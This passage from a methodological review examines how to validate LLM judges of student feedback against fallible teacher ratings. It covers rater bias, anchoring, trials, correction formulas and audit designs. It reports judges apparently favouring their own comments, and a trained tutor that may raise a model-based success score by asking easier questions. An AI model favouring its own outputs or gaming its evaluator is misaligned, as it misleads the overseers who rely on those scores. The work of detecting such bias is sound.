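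Five experienced teachers saw the three comments on each skill without their labels and chose the one that would best help the student learn. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.019, which is no better than chance. But the teachers' choices were far from random:

| Teacher | Plain corrections | Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick | Hattie and Timperley |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 131 |
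| 2 | 46 | 87 | 17 |
| 3 | 13 | 52 | 85 |
| 4 | 32 | 20 | 98 |
| 5 | 30 | 92 | 28 |

A teacher who picked at random would have chosen each type about 50 times. Teacher 1 chose the Hattie and Timperley comments 131 times and teacher 2 only 17 times, and each teacher kept one favourite type across all five skills. Averaging their choices would hide this real disagreement about teaching, because two of the five teachers rarely chose the most popular type overall.

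Kappa also leaves out some of the agreement here. Teachers 1 and 3 both usually preferred the Hattie and Timperley comments, so they would have picked the same comment about 54% of the time even if they had ignored the essays. Kappa subtracts this as chance agreement, although it comes from a preference they share. Their near-zero kappa means only that they didn't agree on which essays were exceptions. That disagreement may well be noise, since the teachers had to choose one comment even when two seemed equally good.

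The two teachers who preferred the Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick comments also gave themselves the highest scores on a questionnaire about their knowledge of feedback. Cavalcanti and colleagues treat this as an important explanation, but with five teachers it could easily be a coincidence.

Coyne and colleagues also found signs of real disagreement. When they went back over the ratings with the teachers, in some cases each teacher stood by a different rating and gave a reason for it.

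Teachers sometimes appear to disagree only because they chose to comment on different things. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Dai and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 commented on aspects of students' project proposals that the instructor had not mentioned. A human assessor approved 90.1% of those comments. So when a teacher doesn't mention a point, that is only weak evidence that a comment about it would be wrong.

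Noise in the human ratings also limits how well a judge can score against them. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), two volunteer university students ranked three possible tutor replies at each of 50 points in maths tutoring dialogues, by how likely each reply was to get a correct answer from the student. Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.06, or almost no agreement. Their scores for teaching quality correlated at only 0.15 with each other, but at an average of 0.27 with GPT-4o's.

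It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4o was the better rater. But if the two people's errors are independent, even a perfect judge could not correlate with one of them more strongly than this:

highest expected correlation = √(correlation between the two raters)

The limit here is about 0.39 (√0.15). A correlation of 0.27 could come from a good judge or from a mediocre one that shares a preference with both raters.

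Unreliable human marks can also make a model look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) covers physics essays on which human markers agreed very little. Given only the mark scheme, the models gave an average mark of 53.6, while the human markers averaged 66.3. After seeing five marked examples, the models averaged 64.0. The researchers warn that a model can learn the usual range of marks this way without learning to tell a good essay from a weak one.

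### What sways human raters

Teachers may rate feedback lower if they think AI wrote it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Mertens and colleagues randomly labelled AI-written messages as coming from AI or from a teacher. Teachers rated the messages labelled as AI less credible, less useful and less fair, and 73% preferred the message labelled as a teacher's.

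Bias in expert ratings can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose experts know the source of each comment and take 0.4 points off the machine-written ones. A judge that rates every comment correctly would then show a self-preference of 0.4 points on the difference-in-differences, entirely because of the experts' deduction.

Hiding the source should reduce this problem, but raters may still guess. In an experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues gave each of 273 trainee teachers one of 30 messages about a learning goal for a maths lesson, written by experts, fellow students or ChatGPT. The trainees identified ChatGPT's messages 36% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Those who thought a fellow student had written ChatGPT's message rated it 1.2 points higher out of 10 for usefulness than those who recognised it. They may instead have assumed that a person wrote the message because they liked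 it.

The trainees' guesses followed length more than quality. Messages they attributed to experts were about 39 words longer than those they attributed to ChatGPT. In the Brazilian study, longer types of comment were more popular, with averages of 75, 62 and 57 words from most to least popular. Length can't be the whole explanation, because teachers 2 and 5 chose the longest type least often. Nobody seems to have measured how much length alone adds to a teacher's rating of essay feedback. This is a serious gap, because comparing teachers' ratings with those of model judges would not reveal a preference for length that both share.

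Tone has a similar effect. The trainees rated warmer messages as fairer and more useful, but they didn't follow more of the suggestions in them. Messages with stronger instructional content also got higher ratings, and the trainees followed more of their suggestions. Scarlatos and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4, when used as a judge, tended to accept maths feedback that sounded convincing, even when the feedback misidentified the student's error.

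How researchers check ratings can also introduce bias. Coyne and colleagues used a rubric from *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), in which teachers rated comments without knowing who had written them. But the researchers reviewed every low rating of a human-written comment and only some of the low ratings of machine-written ones. If any ratings changed as a result, the human-written comments probably benefited more.

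Experts can also move towards a judge's rating if they see it first, an effect known as anchoring. Researchers measure it like this:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

A weight of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, the average weight was 0.51, so people moved about halfway to the AI's estimate on average. They did this whether or not it made their own estimates more accurate, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect.

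No one appears to have measured this effect in teachers rating feedback. If it were the same size, an expert who would have given the comment about Rosa Parks's flyers a 2 for accuracy would give it about 3.5 after seeing the judge's 5. The penalty for their disagreement in quadratic weighted kappa would fall from 56% of the maximum to 14%, making the judge look much better even though it hadn't improved.

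Some researchers validate judges this way. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), two people reviewed 282 tutoring chats and said whether they agreed with the scores GPT-5 mini had already given. On one set of 28 chats, they accepted the judge's scores 71% of the time on average, but barely agreed with each other about which scores to accept. Their agreement with the judge might have been lower if they had scored the chats themselves first.

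### Can fallible experts check a model?

Expert ratings can be useful as long as experts make different mistakes from the judge. This holds even if experts are no more accurate overall, which is possible because they disagree with each other and have biases of their own.

In the earlier example, 120 of the 1,000 comments contain the misconception about "because" and 80 contain slips. The judge that shares the misconception rates 86.4% of the comments correctly. An expert who catches only 70% of each kind of error and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound comments would rate 86.0% correctly, slightly fewer than the judge.

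The judge passes 936 comments, of which the expert rejects about 175. About 80 of these rejections are mistakes, but 84 concern the same misconception, a pattern that anyone reading all 175 would soon notice. A second judge with that misconception would reject only about 13 of the 936, all by mistake.

The tutoring study had a similar result. GPT-4o gave its own replies 9.40 out of 10 and those of a smaller, specially trained Llama model 9.37. The two volunteers gave them 8.07 and 8.55, a statistically significant difference, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4o had favoured itself. The volunteers weren't teachers and hardly agreed on individual replies, but comparing their averages with GPT-4o's showed a possible bias that couldn't be seen from GPT-4o's ratings alone.

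Expert ratings work as an outside standard only if the experts don't share the models' error. Some teachers tell pupils never to begin a sentence with "because", and a panel of such teachers would approve all 120 comments. A grammar book could settle whether that rule is correct, but no reference book covers what a particular student should work on next, which is one reason to look at students' results.

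### What students think of the feedback

Students' opinions are the easiest results to collect. In the English course, students could click "like" or "dislike" on each comment. They clicked on about 3% of the comments they viewed, and 92% of the clicks were likes. Teachers had given the liked comments an average of 4.12 out of 5 and the disliked ones 3.83, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers and students were responding to fundamentally different things.

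That may be too strong, because the whole course had only 45 dislikes and the comparison could easily have missed a modest link. When students explained a dislike, they always complained that the comment was wrong or that it highlighted the wrong words, and accuracy was also among the points teachers agreed on most. Both groups liked the template system least, though the difference was much larger for teachers.

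Students' ratings have biases too:

- Nazaretsky (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, found that students rated AI feedback lower once they knew its source.
- In *Quality counts?*, an AI label lowered 173 students' trust in the provider, but they still rated better feedback more highly.
- In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, students found identical feedback more useful under a human label, but the label made no clear difference to how much they engaged with the revision.
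- When Weidlich (2025), in *Teacher peer or AI*, hid the source from 90 students, they found teachers' feedback less fair and harder to accept than feedback from peers or a language model.

The last result doesn't mean that the teachers' feedback was worse, since useful criticism can be hard to accept.

### The FeedbackWriter trial

A better test is whether students' work improves. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The students wrote two essays and revised each one after feedback from one of 11 teaching assistants.

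In one condition, the assistants used FeedbackWriter, a system built on GPT-4o. For each rubric item, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the item and drafted a comment. The assistants could use, edit or ignore these suggestions. In the other, they had the same rubric and a similar screen but no AI suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants and their class sections to a condition for the first essay, then swapped the conditions for the second.

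Average scores rose from 47% to 69% with FeedbackWriter and from 50% to 67% without it. After adjusting for the first draft and other factors, Lu and colleagues estimate that FeedbackWriter added 5 percentage points, or about two rubric items (Cohen's d = 0.50). The assistants wrote 286 words of feedback per essay with FeedbackWriter and 157 without it, so some of the benefit may have come from the amount of feedback.

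However, GPT-4o scored the essays, using the same steps FeedbackWriter had used to find problems in them. Suppose a student explains that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax, but GPT-4o doesn't recognise the wording. FeedbackWriter marks the item as missing, the assistant passes on the suggestion, and the student adds a more conventional sentence. GPT-4o now counts the item as met, so the score rises even though the student already understood the point. In the other condition, an assistant who recognised the original explanation would leave it alone, and the score would not rise.

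Lu and colleagues address the risk of bias by pointing out that the students wrote the essays themselves and that the suggestions didn't contain the answers. This makes self-preference less likely, but the feedback and the scores could still share a standard.

An expert also checked 60 essays, which took more than 13 hours. GPT-4o agreed with the expert on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements, or about five disagreements per essay. Errors would mostly cancel out if they were equally common in both conditions, but we can't tell whether they were because the published agreement rate combines all the essays. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about as accurate as GPT-4o, though they may have made the same mistakes.

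As further support, Lu and colleagues report that 88.7% of GPT-4o's judgements matched the assistants' final ones, but the assistants had seen GPT-4o's judgements first, so anchoring could account for some of that agreement. In interviews the term before the trial, four of five experienced assistants from the course wanted to make their own judgement before reading the AI's.

### Better revisions and learning

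A student can follow a comment without understanding it. A student told to mention that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes can add the sentence and improve the essay. Learning means being able to spot the same gap in another essay without help.

Lu and colleagues tested this with an optional quiz after each revision. Human graders scored the quizzes without knowing the student's condition. Average scores were 59% with FeedbackWriter and 56% without it. The second quiz was much harder, and more of the students in the comparison condition took it, which is enough to explain the gap. After adjustment, the difference was −0.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

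The adjustment is flawed because it holds the quality of the final draft constant, which would remove any learning that came from writing a better revision. But the published estimates imply that this learning accounted for less than half a percentage point, so the conclusion barely changes. The researchers suggest that revising one essay gives students too little practice with each idea.

Chen and colleagues summarise several other trials, which had mixed results:

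| Trial | Result with AI feedback | Later result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues (2024), 459 school students' English essays | Better revisions than with no feedback (d = 0.19) | No significant gain on a new essay (d = 0.13) |
| Zhou and colleagues (2025), 257 programming students | Higher scores and less unproductive repetition | Almost all the benefits disappeared |
| Pankiewicz and Baker (2025), 248 programming students | Less confusion and frustration | Faster work, but no difference in scores |
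| Kinder and colleagues (2025), 269 trainee teachers | Longer time spent on each word of the feedback | Better reasons for a new decision, but no more correct decisions |

In the essay trial, the effects on the revision and on the new essay were too similar for us to conclude that the benefit faded. It may have been too small to detect. The programming results are better evidence that help can improve current work without a lasting benefit.

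Students can also learn more without writing much better essays, so essay quality can be a poor measure of learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without access to AI tools. Students with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and the gain was still there a week later, but the quality of their essays changed little. These students had general access to AI rather than feedback on their drafts, so the study doesn't measure the effect of such feedback.

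People rather than a model graded those essays. Three or four graders scored each essay without knowing whether the student had used AI. However, Contractor and Reyes told the graders that they were more likely to win a bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders. This encourages consistency, but it could also encourage graders to guess the conventional score instead of giving their own.

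### When a model plays the student

Trials with real students are slow, so some researchers use a model as the student, as in the FeedEval experiment with simulated revisions. This makes the evaluation circular again, because the test of whether the feedback worked then depends on a model.

The tutoring study shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained the Llama tutor partly on the predictions of a "student model", which estimates how likely a student is to answer correctly after each reply. They then used the same model to evaluate the tutor. It predicted a 65% chance of a correct answer after the Llama tutor's replies, compared with 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after human tutors'.

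In one dialogue, a student had to work out the profit on chocolate-dipped strawberries. The human tutor reminded the student about the cost and said to try again, and the predicted chance of a correct answer was 33%. The trained tutor instead asked what $50 divided by 2 was, and the prediction rose to 84%. The student would probably get that right, but it is a much easier question. A small step may be good teaching for a student who is stuck. But a tutor can also raise this score by asking easier questions, and the student model doesn't measure whether a student could solve the next problem alone.

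The volunteers' rankings agreed with the student model about as poorly as they agreed with each other, so they offer little reassurance. Researchers can at least check whether a simulated student behaves like a real one. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), human raters agreed closely on how well simulated students matched real ones in correctness, errors and language. But a realistic reply is not evidence of learning, and the researchers in the tutoring study say their tutor needs testing with real students.

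## How to design an expert review that can find shared bias

A model that rates its own comments highly may do so because of self-preference, shared errors or shared standards, and its scores can't show which. To tell these apart, a developer needs comments from several authors, judges that are related to those authors in different ways, and experts whose ratings no model has influenced. No published study of essay feedback appears to have had all three, but a single review could combine them.

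### A crossed design

This version would suit a small team:

1. Pick 100 essays at random from those that students actually submitted.
2. Have two models from different developers, A and B, and a group of teachers comment on every essay under the same instructions. This gives 300 comments.
3. Remove greetings, formatting and other clues to the author, but don't shorten the comments, since students would get them at full length.
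4. Have at least two other teachers rate every comment without knowing who wrote it or seeing any model's score.
5. Have four judges rate every comment separately. These are model A, another model from A's family, model B, and an unrelated model C.

Because every judge rates every comment, the developer can compare judges on the same comments. Awuni and colleagues used this kind of design for chatbot answers, and some of their precautions are worth copying. They hid the models' names from three human annotators and dropped one annotator under rules they had set before measuring any bias. The family preference they found remained when they controlled for the other two annotators' labels. But those two agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

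Their judges also chose a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order of the two answers changed. Rating each comment separately avoids this problem. A team that compares comments in pairs should show each pair in both orders.

### What each comparison shows

Suppose the developer subtracts the experts' average rating from each judge's average. These invented results are in points on a scale from 1 to 5:

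| Judge | Model A's comments | Model B's comments | Teachers' comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Model B | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Model C (unrelated) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

To look for self-preference, a study can compare A with C on A's comments and subtract any difference between them on the teachers' comments. Here that gives (0.9 − 0.5) − (0.1 − 0.1), or 0.4 points. Doing the same with the other model from A's family would show whether the preference extends to related models.

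The experts' ratings cancel out of this calculation, and so does any bias that A and C share. To find a shared bias, the developer has to compare the judges with the experts. In that comparison, all three judges overrate machine-written comments, and even the unrelated judge overrates them by 0.4 points more than it overrates the teachers' comments.

Expert ratings also help when a model's comments are worse than other models' comments. Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulate a judge whose own answers are worse, so its self-preference partly offsets the difference in quality. Without outside ratings, that judge would look less biased than it is.

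The extra 0.4 points that A gives itself could still come from shared errors. To check, the developer can split A's comments into those the experts found sound and those they found faulty. Suppose A and C give the sound comments the same scores, but A scores the faulty 20% two points higher than C does. This difference accounts for the full 0.4 points, and A is probably missing its own mistakes. If A instead gives sound and faulty comments the same extra credit, self-preference is more likely.

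To find a shared standard, the developer should look at comments that contain no false statements but that the experts rated much lower than the judges did. Many might be long lists of minor corrections, for example.

### Experts should rate before they see a score

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 and some without. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, and the models then scored significantly better against those people's labels. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Experienced teachers may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but a review meant to test a judge shouldn't rely on their doing so.

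Experts can still benefit from seeing the judge's verdict after they have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label facts about speakers, showed annotators the model's answers only after they had recorded theirs. The model's answers sometimes included things that people had overlooked. In a review of feedback, experts could record a rating, see the judge's reasons, and then rate the comment again. The first rating would be used to test the judge, and the second to decide what to do with the comment.

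As in the paired test described earlier, the experts shouldn't see descriptions of the students at this stage.

### Experts should also judge without the rubric

If experts and model judges use the same rubric, they can agree because neither scores what the rubric leaves out. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a test of models on expert writing tasks, notes that instructors often add private criteria specific to the assignment, because public rubrics for writing tend to be too general. In the study of lesson activities by Wang and colleagues, the model judge gave nearly every system top marks on several criteria, and the largest difference between systems was less than 7% of the scale. Teachers' written comments distinguished the activities better than rubric scores did.

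Experts should begin by reading only the essay and writing down what the student should work on next. They should then read the comment and say whether they would send it. They should fill in the rubric last, because seeing it earlier could influence their other answers.

Suppose this produces the following invented averages:

| Rater | Long, accurate list of small fixes | Short comment on the main problem |
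|---|---:|---:|
| Experts without the rubric | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Experts with the rubric | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Judges with the rubric | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The judges look accurate when compared with the experts who used the rubric, but both groups rank the two kinds of comment in the opposite order from the ratings experts gave without the rubric. The developer should fix the rubric before looking for a better judge.

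If the experts' two sets of ratings had matched and only the judges had differed, the judges might have lacked the raters' unwritten conventions. Rao and Callison-Burch suspected this was part of the problem with the learner essays. A developer could test this by giving the judges a few of the experts' marked examples and checking whether their ratings of new comments then match the experts' ratings.

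### Why reviewing only disagreements isn't enough

Reviewing the comments on which judges disagree is a sensible way to save expert time, but it can miss an error shared by every judge, because such an error produces no disagreement. Jain and colleagues suggest this approach to reduce the labelling that their correction for judges' errors requires.

Their own results on programming feedback show how much this would miss. Besides the 26% of invalid comments mentioned earlier, all 14 judges passed 58% of the valid ones. If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, the judges would split roughly like this:

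| Judges' verdicts | Comments | Invalid comments among them | Share invalid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Some disagreement | 442 | 54 | 12% |
| All 14 pass it | 556 | 20 | 4% |
| All 14 reject it | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Reviewing only the items on which the judges disagree finds faults about three times as fast, but it misses the 20 faults that every judge passed. Kohli's results on general text are similar. Reviewing every item on which his nine judges disagreed would have found about 90% of the majority vote's mistakes, but missed the 29 that all nine made.

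A better plan is to sample from both groups and weight the results. With time for 200 comments, experts could read 100 of the 442 disputed comments and 100 of the 556 that everyone passed. Each fault found in the first group would count as 4.42, and each one in the second as 5.56. The experts would probably find only three or four faults in the second group, so the estimate would be rough, but it would include faults in comments that everyone passed.

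### Correcting the judge's score

Suppose a judge passes 90% of a new batch, and earlier expert labels show that it passes 96% of sound comments and 75% of faulty ones. The correction formula described earlier, which Lee and colleagues recommend, gives:

true share of sound comments = (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.71

So about 71% of the comments are sound, not 90%. But the answer depends heavily on the false approval rate:

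| False approval rate | Corrected share of sound comments |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | 83% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 85% | 45% |
| 90% | 0% |

The correction is so sensitive because this judge passes faulty comments almost as often as sound ones. The pass rate can only fall between 75% (if every comment is faulty) and 96% (if every comment is sound), so a small error in either limit greatly changes the corrected result.

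Measuring the false approval rate well takes more labels than one might expect. If experts label 300 random comments and 10% are faulty, they have only 30 faulty comments to work with. The margin of error is then:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 30) = 0.155

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, a range that includes every rate in the table. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would require about 290 faulty comments, or 2,900 randomly chosen ones.

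In the work by Jain and colleagues, experts spent an estimated 200 hours labelling about 5,060 comments from five models, or 2.4 minutes per comment. They found 330 invalid comments, which works out to 36 minutes of expert time for each one. Feedback on essays would probably take longer to label, because the expert has to read the essay.

### Planted faults

An easier way to get enough faulty comments is to make them. An expert takes a sound comment and adds a fault, such as a request for evidence that the essay already contains. With 150 of these comments, the margin of error for a rate of 75% falls to about 7 percentage points.

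A test set with this many faults can still be usable, even though a normal batch has far fewer. Lee and colleagues show that their correction works when the labelled set and the new batch have different shares of faulty comments, as long as the judge passes the same proportion of the faulty comments in each. For a judge like the one above, their formula gives a smaller margin of error when the labelled set has nearly equal numbers of sound and faulty comments.

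Planted faults can easily break that requirement. An expert may plant obvious mistakes that the judge catches, while the generator's real mistakes are plausible ones that the judge misses. If the judge passes 40% of planted faults and 75% of real ones, the corrected share for the batch above comes out at 89% instead of 71%. Asking a model to plant the faults could be worse, because it may not produce the kinds of mistakes it would overlook.

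There is some evidence that specially assembled test sets can mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score research proposals. Google's Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a set that included proposals chosen for being clean or flawed, but only 0.11 stricter on a larger, more ordinary set. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 was larger on the ordinary set (0.73) than on the first set (0.45).

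The best source of planted faults is probably the generator's own mistakes. When experts find a real fault in one of A's comments, they can write the same fault into a comment by a teacher and one by B, keeping the length and tone similar. This also allows the same-flaw test described earlier, which separates shared errors from self-preference. If the judge passes a much smaller share of the planted faults than of the 30 or so natural faults from the random sample, the developer shouldn't use the planted ones to correct the judge's scores.

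### Borrowing labels from other generators

Jain and colleagues tried to avoid needing expert labels for every new generator. They had 14 models judge one another's programming feedback, which gave 196 pass rates. Each pass rate depends on the generator's quality and the judge's two error rates, so there were 42 unknowns, three for each model. They used regression to estimate the values that best fitted all the pass rates, and used expert labels for some of the generators to keep the estimates close to the known answers.

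Without labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 percentage points, which was worse than simple voting's. With labels for one generator, the method matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its largest error fell to 1.2 points, the paper's headline figure.

That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only six generators had expert labels, so using five left one to test. The 1.2 points therefore appears to be the average of six errors, one for each generator, not an upper limit. The generators were also similar in quality, so guessing that each one matched the average of the other five would have been wrong by only 2.3 points on average.

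Shared errors would also break the method's assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every generator. Regression can help track the average quality of several similar generators, but it doesn't test for shared bias.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Labelling the new batch directly may be simpler than correcting the judge's score. If experts label 300 random comments from it, they can estimate the share of sound ones to within about 5 percentage points without using the judge. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, human ratings alone gave more precise results than any of the corrected judges did with the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge did better.

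A developer can also combine the two, by having experts label part of the batch and the judge rate all of it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt work out how much this can help. The gain depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts':

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − correlation²)

A gain of 2 means that 150 labels plus the judge's ratings are as informative as 300 labels alone. Their theorem states that the gain can't exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, however many ratings the judge supplies. The result depends on several assumptions:

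- Each output is either good or bad, and the expert labels are correct.
- Experts label a random sample of the evaluated model's outputs.
- The estimate must be right on average for every model, without assuming that the judge has the same error rates for all of them.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are good.

The last assumption is the theorem's definition of a judge that is "no more capable", and it often holds for feedback. In the earlier example based on the programming study, the judge agreed with experts on 90.7% of the comments, and 92.5% of the comments were sound.

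The limit is looser when judging is much easier than writing, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises to 4. The regression by Jain and colleagues assumes that judges' error rates carry over from one generator to another, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

In practice the gain is often well below 2. The judge in the 90% example agrees with experts on 76% of comments, slightly more than the 71% that are sound, so the theorem's limit doesn't strictly apply. Even so, the formula gives a gain of only 1.11, which means that 300 labels with this judge's help would be as useful as about 333 without it.

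This result is about estimating average quality. A judge that adds little to that estimate could still help find individual comments that a teacher should read.

### Full review, spot checks and teacher-guided training

Experts can read every comment before students see it, check a random sample, or use their choices to train the generator. These methods catch different problems.

Full review is the only one of the three that can stop a particular bad comment. At the programming experts' speed, reading 1,000 comments would take 40 hours. Full review also works only if teachers keep paying attention, and *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites evidence that teachers often pass on AI feedback with little or no change.

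Spot checks are better at finding recurring problems than individual mistakes. The chance that a sample contains at least one example is:

1 − (1 − share of comments affected)^(number checked)

If experts review 300 comments, which would take about 12 hours, they have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of comments, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. They also have to recognise the problem when they see it.

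The most detailed example of teacher-guided training comes from a university probability course. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, showed teaching assistants two suggested comments on each answer, one by GPT-4o and one by a small Llama model. The assistants could choose one, edit it or write their own. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model to make the preferred comments more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Each round used an average of about 1,400 preferences and took seven hours on three graphics processors.

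Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time, and found neither acceptable in the remaining 3%. This is good evidence that the model learned what the staff liked, but weaker evidence that its comments were better, because the raters came from the same course whose preferences had shaped the model. The researchers didn't measure whether students learned more.

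The assistants still wrote their own feedback for 49 to 71% of answers in the four rounds without technical problems. Yet GPT-4o rated the trained model's comments higher than the teachers', with averages of 0.72 and 0.68 out of 1. GPT-4o had also identified the points about each student's work that the trained model used to write its comments. If GPT-4o missed a student's mistake at that stage, it could easily miss it again when rating the comment, so a shared error could remain after training.

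| Method | What it catches best | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Bad comments before students see them | Faults that teachers overlook or share | Time to read every comment |
| Spot checks | Common problems, and the judge's error rates | Rare faults and most individual bad comments | Time to read a sample |
| Teacher-guided training | Habits that teachers regularly reject or edit | Errors that teachers accept, and some weaknesses of the original model | Many recorded choices, plus computing |

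Spot checks are probably the best place for most schools to start, with full review for new assignments or comments that could do serious harm. Training makes sense when teachers already review a lot of feedback and their choices can be recorded as they work.

### When a new version needs new labels

Whether a developer needs new expert labels depends on which part of the system has changed.

| Change | What to do |
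|---|---|
| New judge, or a new prompt for the judge | Have it rate the comments that experts have already labelled |
| New or retrained generator, or a new prompt for it | Have experts label a sample of the new comments |
| New rubric | Have experts redo the rubric ratings but keep their free ratings |
| Different kind of assignment or student | Have experts label a sample from the new setting |

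When only the judge changes, the experts' labels are still valid because the comments are the same. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 ratings of a fixed set of labelled items. The first thing to check is whether it still separates good items from bad ones. A judge that gives nearly every item the same score shouldn't be used. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each.

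The developer should then check whether the new version's rankings differ from the old version's by more than the old version's own rankings vary when it scores the same items twice. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount couldn't make their scores match. In a case like that, the developer would have to score everything again with the new version or keep the old one. If only the average has moved, the developer can use the labelled items to adjust it. Zhang and Yang chose their cutoffs after seeing some of the results, and their main tests didn't involve feedback, so a developer should treat the cutoffs as a starting point.

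A new generator needs new labels even if the judge stays the same, because the judge's error rates may be different on the new generator's comments. A random sample of 100 new comments would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any problem that affects at least 3% of them. If the experts find a new kind of fault, they can plant it in other comments and measure how often the judge passes it.
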